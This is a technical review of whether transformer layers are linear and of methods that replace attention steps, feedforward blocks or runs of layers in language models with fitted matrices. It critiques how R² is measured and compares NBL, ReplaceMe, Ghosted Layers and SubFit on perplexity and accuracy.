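Razzhigaev and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformer layers were almost perfectly linear, with scores of about 0.99. They took the residual stream before a layer, x, and after it, y, subtracted the means, and computed the share of y's variance that the best linear map from x explains. This score is the R² for the whole stream, including the part that the residual connection copies from x.

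The effect of the copy is easy to calculate. Write y = x + u, where u is what the layer adds. If the matrix A is the best linear fit to u, then I + A is the best fit to y, and both leave exactly the same error. Only the variance in the denominator changes, so

1 − R²(y) = (1 − R²(u)) × Var(u) / Var(y)

where Var is the total variance over all coordinates. If u is a tenth the size of y, the variance ratio is 0.01. The score for y is then at least 0.99, even if no matrix can predict anything about u.

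Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledged that layers add little compared with the size of the stream, and that the score "significantly decreases" without the residual part. They show this drop only in a graph. Their headline score is better evidence that a single layer makes only a small change to the stream than that the change is linear.

*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) reported high linearity both with and without the residual part in two models that process images and text. The formula for the score without the residual part subtracts x from y but doesn't divide by the variance of the difference. As written, it gives exactly the same score as the formula with the residual part, because the matrix can absorb the subtraction. The paper also used only 1,563 text tokens, each with 4,096 coordinates, and a matrix can usually fit any outputs perfectly when there are fewer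 tokens than coordinates. The results are therefore weak evidence that the layers' own contributions are linear.

### Why do the figures for GPT-2 disagree?

Depending on the study, GPT-2's layers appear almost perfectly linear or mostly nonlinear:

| Study | What the matrix predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | The whole stream after a layer | R² close to 1 |
| Salfati | What a layer adds, including attention | R² of about 0.95 in every layer |
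| Whipp | The output of a feedforward block | R² from 0.22 to 0.996 |
| Balogh (GPT-2 Medium) | The output of a feedforward block | Perplexity up 1.6% to 12.3% |

Salfati's uniform R² of 0.95 probably reflects the method. The fit predicts just enough of the largest output directions to cover 95 per cent of the variance, so R² can't be much higher than 0.95. A result close to this limit in every layer means that the matrix predicts those directions almost perfectly on the calibration data, though in GPT-2 there may be only a few of them. Salfati's R² also doesn't subtract the mean, so a constant output counts as explained variance. The published table gives GPT-2 values for layers 15, 25 and 31, although the model has only 12 layers, so the 0.95 is best taken as a rough summary.

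Whipp's figures are the most informative about how nonlinear GPT-2's feedforward blocks are, because they exclude attention and the residual copy and come from held-out tokens. Readers still need to see the median R² alongside them.

Balogh's small increases in perplexity are compatible with Whipp's low R² values. A strongly nonlinear block can be replaced by a linear map with little increase in perplexity if the block adds little to the residual stream, because even a large relative error in its output is then small compared with the stream.

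### Why the diagonal shortcut does not work here

A high condition number doesn't prove that inputs are correlated, because decorrelated inputs with very unequal variances also have one. The huge values in the residual stream are better evidence. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) notes that a few outlier dimensions dominate the variance of transformer activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the affected coordinates become large together, in almost fixed ratios, so they are strongly correlated.

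In LLaMA-2-7B, the two largest values average 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose their coordinates, x₁ and x₂, are close to zero at all other tokens, and that an output equals x₁. The correct coefficients are [1, 0], but the shortcut divides average products by average squares and gives about [1, −1.70]. At the token with the huge values, it predicts 2,557 + 1.70 × 1,507, or about 5,100, which is twice the correct output. The error in the coefficients is the shortcut's error term BED⁻¹, which has a large E in this example.

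Decorrelating the stream first would fix this, but it would save no work over the full formula, as with any network trained in the ordinary way. NBL and ReplaceMe, two methods for replacing layers of larger language models, accordingly fit their matrices without the shortcut.

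## Can layers of a large language model be replaced by fitted matrices?

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 replace parts of language models with matrices fitted to recorded activations, in some cases in models with as many as 70 billion parameters. They build on closed-form replacement but do not rely on decorrelated activations, so they fit the matrices with either the full least-squares formula or an optimiser such as Adam. The formula requires inverting a matrix, which takes little compute because a model with eight billion parameters typically has a stream of only 4,096 numbers. Inverting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about as many operations as running the model on nine tokens.

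### Replacing attention

An attention step computes each token's output from the vectors of that token and all earlier ones. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) replace this step with an affine map. Their method, NBL, computes a token's output as Bx + b, where x is that token's own vector. B and b come from the usual formulas for a fit with an intercept, and the residual connection stays.

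A layer replaced this way can no longer pass information between tokens. Suppose each token's vector is a single number with mean zero, and attention returns the average of a token's number and the previous token's. If neighbouring numbers have correlation c, the best map from the token's own number has an R² of (1 + c)/2, which is 0.5 for uncorrelated tokens and 0.9 for a correlation of 0.8. The replacement therefore works only where other tokens add little to what the token's own vector already contains. In later layers, that vector includes context gathered by earlier attention steps, which may be why NBL ranks all of layers 16 to 31 of Mistral-7B as easier to replace than any of layers 0 to 15.

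Replacing attention with an affine map mainly improves speed and reduces working memory. The number of operations in attention grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to store keys and values for every token. The affine map avoids both. Replacing 12 of 32 attention layers cuts this storage from 32 to 20 gigabytes for 64 texts of 4,096 tokens. The model itself hardly shrinks. In Mistral-7B, a matrix with 16.8 million entries replaces about 42 million attention weights in a layer with 218 million parameters.

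Erdogan and colleagues compared NBL with DROP, a method that deletes attention layers without replacing them. The table gives Mistral-7B's average score on eight question-answering tests. The original model scores 70.2.

| Attention layers affected | Deleted | Replaced by matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| 8 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| 12 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| 16 | 52.9 | 58.8 |

According to the published rankings, both methods chose the same layers at every level, so the differences come from the matrices. With eight layers replaced, most of the success is due to the layers' redundancy, because deleting them lowers the score by less than a point. The standard errors are about 0.4, so the matrices' advantage of 0.6 points could be due to chance. Their advantage is clear at 16 layers, but the model has then lost much of its ability. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, its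 score falls from 62.3 with 12 matrices to 33.0 with 16.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, scored 62.4 with 12 matrices, compared with 63.6 originally and 60.7 with 12 layers deleted. With the matrices, it generated text 32 per cent faster. However, these tests don't require long chains of reasoning. Erdogan and colleagues also show a different model's answers to one mathematical word problem, which were correct with 12 matrices and incoherent with 16.

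In a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B, replacing 32 of the 80 attention layers with NBL's fitted matrices left the average score unchanged at 76.0, while deleting 32 lowered it to 75.7. Replacing 54 layers lowered the average to 65.4, compared with 48.3 when 54 were deleted.

Erdogan and colleagues timed the calculation on random matrices with the dimensions of three Llama models to estimate how its running time grows with model size. On two A100 graphics cards, ranking and fitting every layer took about 14 minutes at the 8-billion-parameter size, 1.75 hours at 70 billion and 13 hours at 405 billion. These times exclude running the model to record activations, and there are no accuracy results for the largest model. For the real 8-billion-parameter model, the whole process took less than half an hour on one card.

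### The wrong calibration text can make a matrix worse than nothing

Erdogan and colleagues describe NBL as stable across calibration datasets, but their perplexity results are less reassuring. They replaced eight attention layers, calibrating on either Wikipedia text or C4, a collection of web pages, and tested each model on both datasets.

| Model and test text | Layers deleted | Matrices fitted on the same kind of text | Matrices fitted on the other kind |
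|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wikipedia | 7.39–7.48 | 7.18 | 9.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, C4 | 11.35–11.40 | 11.37 | 12.22 |
| Mistral-7B, Wikipedia | 6.81 | 5.59 | 7.33 |
| Mistral-7B, C4 | 9.20 | 9.08 | 9.85 |

Matrices fitted on the other kind of text did worse than deletion in all four cases. One would expect this from a nonlinear layer, because its best matrix changes with the distribution of its inputs. Both texts are ordinary English prose, so the penalty could be larger for code or other languages.

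### Canonical correlations

To choose layers, NBL uses canonical correlation analysis, which measures how strongly two sets of variables are linearly related. It whitens both the inputs x and the outputs y, then computes the matrix of covariances between them:

K = Cov(y)^(−1/2) Cov(y, x) Cov(x)^(−1/2)

The singular values of K are the canonical correlations, ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. The largest is the highest correlation that a weighted sum of the outputs can have with a weighted sum of the inputs. Each later one is the highest correlation between sums uncorrelated with the earlier sums. If every ρᵢ is 1, an affine map reproduces the layer exactly.

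The error of the best affine map is a weighted average:

1 − R² = Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − ρᵢ²)

Here wᵢ is the share of the outputs' variance along the i-th left singular vector of K, so the weights add up to 1. Erdogan and colleagues replace every weight by 1, which gives an upper bound:

1 − R² ≤ Σᵢ (1 − ρᵢ²)

The bound is very loose for layers with thousands of outputs. If a layer has 4,096 outputs and every ρᵢ² is 0.99, the true error is 0.01 but the bound is about 41. The error, 1 − R², is never above 1 for a least-squares fit with an intercept, so a bound of 41 gives no information about it.

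The sum can still rank layers, because higher correlations make it smaller, but it ignores how much each direction contributes to the output. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated outputs with variances 99 and 1. If a matrix predicts only the large one, the error is 0.01, and if it predicts only the small one, the error is 0.99. The sum is 1 in both cases. An advantage of treating directions equally is that a few huge activations cannot produce a good score on their own, as they can with R².

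NBL's ranking also depends on how much a layer adds to the stream. The algorithm computes the correlations between x and the stream after attention, x + y, although it fits the matrix to y alone. If r is the part of y that no affine map of x can predict, the ranking score equals the trace of Cov(r) Cov(x + y)⁻¹, which measures r relative to the whole stream. A layer that adds very little therefore gets a good score even if an affine map predicts its output poorly, for the same reason that whole transformer layers looked "secretly linear".

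This helps explain why NBL and DROP select nearly the same layers, since DROP selects those that hardly change the direction of the stream. Erdogan and colleagues conclude that canonical correlations are the more reliable criterion, but their evidence is weak. For 12 layers of Mistral-7B, they report averages of 68.3 and 67.7 for the two rankings, although both select the same 12 layers. For 16 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, they report 62.5 and 58.0, but the eight scores listed for the second ranking also average 62.5.

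### Replacing a run of whole layers

*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) deletes several consecutive layers, including their feedforward blocks, and compensates with one matrix. For a given number of layers, the method selects the run whose input and output streams have the smallest cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors with the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones.

The matrix goes into the last layer before the gap. Let m be the output of that layer's feedforward block, s the stream just before the model adds m, and s′ the stream after the deleted layers in the original model. The aim is to make s + Bm as close as possible to s′, so the least-squares solution is

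B = ⟨(s′ − s)mᵀ⟩⟨mmᵀ⟩⁻¹

The matrix B can then be merged into existing weights. The last step of the feedforward block multiplies its hidden units h by a weight matrix V, so m = Vh and Bm = (BV)h. Storing BV in place of V takes no extra space, and the result is an ordinary transformer with fewer layers.

With 25 per cent of its parameters removed, Llama 2 7B kept 89.9 per cent of its original average score on ten tests when the replacement matrix was fitted by least squares, and 92.5 per cent when the matrix was trained with Adam to minimise cosine distance. These percentages overstate how much ability both versions kept, because a model that guesses also scores above zero. On PIQA, which has two options per question, the cosine version kept 91 per cent of the original score but only 75 per cent of the original's margin over guessing.

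Perplexity shows more of the damage. For Llama 3 8B with 25 per cent removed, perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 3.1 to 21.2 with least squares and 15.9 with the cosine objective. It reached 2,217 with a method that deletes a run of layers without adding a matrix, so the matrix helps greatly but does not restore the model.

The matrix B needs its off-diagonal entries. Restricting B to be diagonal, so that it only rescales each coordinate of m, gave a perplexity of 89. Restricting B to rotations and reflections gave 701. The diagonal restriction differs from the decorrelation shortcut, which assumes that Σ is diagonal but still produces a full B.

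*Ghosted Layers* (Yun, Jo and colleagues, 2026) fits its matrix to the whole stream at the gap, s + m, instead of m alone. The matrix has to be inserted as a separate step because it can't be merged into the feedforward weights. With 7 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers removed, the average score on nine tests was 60.0, compared with 59.7 for ReplaceMe and 67.8 for the original model. With 11 removed, it was 53.9, compared with 51.6 for ReplaceMe. Neither method is guaranteed to have the smaller squared error, because ReplaceMe can treat m differently from s and *Ghosted Layers* can change s. A regression with separate matrices for s and m would fit the calibration data at least as well as either.

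### Why doesn't least squares find the best matrix?

The gap between the two versions of ReplaceMe comes from the objective, not the solver. When Shopkhoev and colleagues minimised the squared error with Adam, they got a perplexity of 20.6, close to the 21.2 they got with the formula.

A better explanation is that, as with single feedforward blocks, the damage depends on an error's direction as well as its size. For a small error δ in the stream after the replaced layers, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, measure the damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new predictions, which is approximately

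½ δᵀFδ

where F, the Fisher information, describes how strongly the predictions respond to each direction of error. Least squares replaces F by the identity matrix.

This would not matter if F were the same for every token. In the notation of the original derivation, setting the derivative of the weighted error to zero gives F(Y − BX)Xᵀ = 0. If F is invertible, multiplying by F⁻¹ gives the ordinary least-squares condition, so B is unchanged. An unrestricted matrix already predicts each output direction as well as it can, regardless of how the directions are weighted.

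The error weights matter if they differ between tokens. Suppose two tokens have inputs 1 and 2 and the layer returns 1 and 4. The least-squares slope without an intercept is (1 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 1.8. If the predictions are ten times as sensitive to errors at the first token, that token gets ten times the weight, and the best slope is (10 + 8)/(10 + 4), or about 1.29.

The cosine objective weights tokens in a way that probably suits transformers better. It counts all tokens equally, whereas in least squares a token whose vectors are ten times longer counts a hundred times as much for the same relative error. It also ignores errors in length, which matter less than errors in direction because each step of the next layers first rescales its input to a standard size. For example, if the correct vector is (10, 0), then (8, 0) has a larger squared error than (10, 1) but points in the correct direction.

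In practice, Shopkhoev and colleagues use a simplified objective that compares the direction of Bm with that of s′ − s. Doubling B doesn't change the direction of Bm, so this objective can't determine B's scale, which must depend on the starting point and the optimiser. The simplified objective still worked slightly better than the full one in most of their comparisons.

Training the matrix on the language-modelling task itself can improve the results considerably. In a shortened Llama 2 7B, with every other weight fixed, this lowered perplexity on LAMBADA from 22.4 to 5.4 and raised the average score from 61.3 to 64.4, compared with 67.5 for the original model. Training all the weights gave only slightly better results, a perplexity of 4.9 and a score of 64.7.

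The calibration text can matter more than the objective. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B kept 89.6 per cent of its original accuracy when the least-squares matrix was fitted to instructions and answers, but only 80.5 per cent when it was fitted to web pages. The amount of text matters less. Shopkhoev and colleagues suggest about 4,096² tokens, or 17 million, because the matrix has that many entries. But each output has its own regression with only 4,096 coefficients, so a million tokens provide about 250 tokens per coefficient. Accuracy was stable with a million tokens, although perplexity continued to improve with more.

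### Replacing attention and feedforward blocks separately

*SubFit*, a method from June 2026, gives each removed attention or feedforward block its own replacement. Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues (2026), in *From Layers to Submodules*, choose the two kinds of block independently, so a layer can lose one and keep the other. Each replacement has the form

g ⊙ x + b + U(x − μ)

The vector g multiplies each coordinate of x by a separate number, b is a constant, μ is the mean input and U is a matrix of limited rank. The fit first computes each entry of g by regressing one output coordinate on the matching input coordinate, with a small penalty on large values. U then predicts what is left over.

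For attention, U has rank 256 and uses the 256 input directions with the most variance. The inputs are decorrelated along these directions, so the diagonal shortcut applies, but the eigendecomposition needed to find them cancels the reduction in computation. A direction with high variance isn't necessarily useful for predicting the output.

The rank limit for feedforward blocks is 4,096. None of the tested models has a stream wider than that, so the limit has no effect, and g and b add nothing to what a full matrix with an intercept can do. To save memory, SubFit uses the same input directions for all the feedforward blocks it replaces. This made almost no difference to perplexity, because when there are as many directions as coordinates, any complete set of them allows the same matrices.

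Cunegatti and colleagues tested SubFit on ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares SubFit with the least-squares version of ReplaceMe, showing how much accuracy the instruction-tuned models kept and by what factor the base models' perplexity rose.

| Share removed | ReplaceMe, accuracy kept | SubFit, accuracy kept | ReplaceMe, perplexity | SubFit, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
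| 12.5% | 92.7% | 93.4% | 1.58× | 1.40× |
| 25% | 81.5% | 84.6% | 4.67× | 2.42× |
| 37.5% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 11.45× | 5.76× |

The comparison slightly favours SubFit because its replacements add back about a tenth of the parameters it removes. The replacements also take time to run, so with 25 per cent removed, Llama-3.1-8B generated text 1.13 times as fast as the original, a smaller speed-up than with ReplaceMe.

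Most of the improvement from fitted matrices comes from those that replace feedforward blocks. A 3-billion-parameter Llama originally had a perplexity of 7.8 on Wikipedia text. With 25 per cent of the model removed, perplexity was about 11,000, both with no replacements and with replacements for attention only. It was 17.0 with replacements for feedforward blocks only and 16.6 with both. The difference is partly because SubFit selects feedforward blocks that a matrix can approximate, including some that the model needs.

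### Which layers should the matrix replace?

Su and colleagues answered this in October 2026 by dividing four models into pairs of adjacent layers and testing every way of removing up to six pairs (four in the largest model), with and without ReplaceMe's least-squares matrices. This produced about 53,000 shortened models. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text with eight layers removed.

| Model | Original | Best deletion, no matrix | ReplaceMe's choice, with matrix | Best choice with matrices |
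|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.5 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.0 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7 | 33.6 | 40.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.0 | 23.1 | 21.3 | 19.1 |

In two of the four models, replacing ReplaceMe's chosen layers with a matrix worked less well than removing better-chosen layers without adding a matrix. Over all the levels tested, ReplaceMe's perplexity was 11 to 189 per cent above the best possible with matrices. Each perplexity comes from only 16 passages of 256 tokens, so small differences are uncertain, but these differences are large.

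The best layers to remove depend on whether a matrix replaces them. Deleting two nearby layers usually does more harm than the sum of deleting each alone, so without matrices it is better to spread the deletions out. A single run of consecutive layers, or nearly a single run, is best for replacement because one matrix fitted across the whole run includes the layers' combined effect. Matrices for separate runs can interfere with one another, because each is fitted as if the rest of the model were intact. In Gemma-3-4B, adding matrices to the best set of deletions raised perplexity from 46.7 to 50.6.

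Su and colleagues therefore propose removing one layer at a time and testing each candidate with its matrix in place. This gave 20 to 66 per cent lower perplexity than ReplaceMe on models with up to 27 billion parameters. The best layers to remove aren't always consecutive. To remove 13 of Gemma's 34 layers, the search selected eight consecutive layers and five separate ones.

Two features of SubFit may explain why it succeeds with scattered blocks despite these results. It provides a matrix for every block it removes, while ReplaceMe has only one for each run of consecutive blocks, so SubFit has less to gain from removing consecutive blocks. SubFit also fits its feedforward replacements after replacing attention, which lets them adjust to some of the earlier errors. Nobody appears to have tested every selection of blocks for SubFit's kind of replacement.

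### How much can the matrices replace?

The methods differ in what they remove and in how soon they fail without retraining.

| Method | What a matrix replaces | Weights added | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBL | One attention step | One matrix per step | MMLU score near guessing with 16 of 32 steps replaced |
| ReplaceMe | A run of whole layers | None | Perplexity five to seven times higher at 25% |
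| Ghosted Layers | A run of whole layers | One matrix per run | Accuracy down 14 points with 11 of 32 layers removed |
| SubFit | One attention or feedforward block | About a tenth of those removed | Perplexity nearly six times higher at 37.5% |

NBL looks the safest partly because it removes the least. When Erdogan and colleagues used it to replace eight whole layers of Mistral-7B, the average fell to 59.4, compared with 70.0 when they replaced eight attention steps. Replacing a whole layer saves more time than replacing an attention step, but replacing 12 attention steps gave nearly the same speed as replacing eight whole layers, with an average of 68.3.

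All of these methods need at least a modest dataset and access to the model's activations, but only heavy compression requires retraining. ReplaceMe's average accuracy fell from 64.6 per cent with an eighth of the model removed to 60.7 with a quarter, 51.0 with three eighths and 38.6 with half. Shopkhoev and colleagues conclude that a linear map is not enough at higher compression levels and that some retraining becomes necessary.

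Retraining doesn't always help much. Erdogan and colleagues fine-tuned NBL's matrices with LoRA, which learns a low-rank correction to existing weights. With 16 attention steps replaced in the DeepSeek model, this raised the average score only from 56.8 to 58.2, compared with 63.6 for the original model. They used only 5,000 texts, so longer training might recover more, but a per-token matrix can't bring in information from other tokens however well it is trained.

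Larger models lose less accuracy when fitted matrices replace some of their layers. When ReplaceMe removed a quarter of the parameters, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters kept 88 per cent of its original accuracy, one with 8 billion kept 92 per cent and one with 70 billion kept 97 per cent. The largest model kept 91 per cent with three eighths removed.
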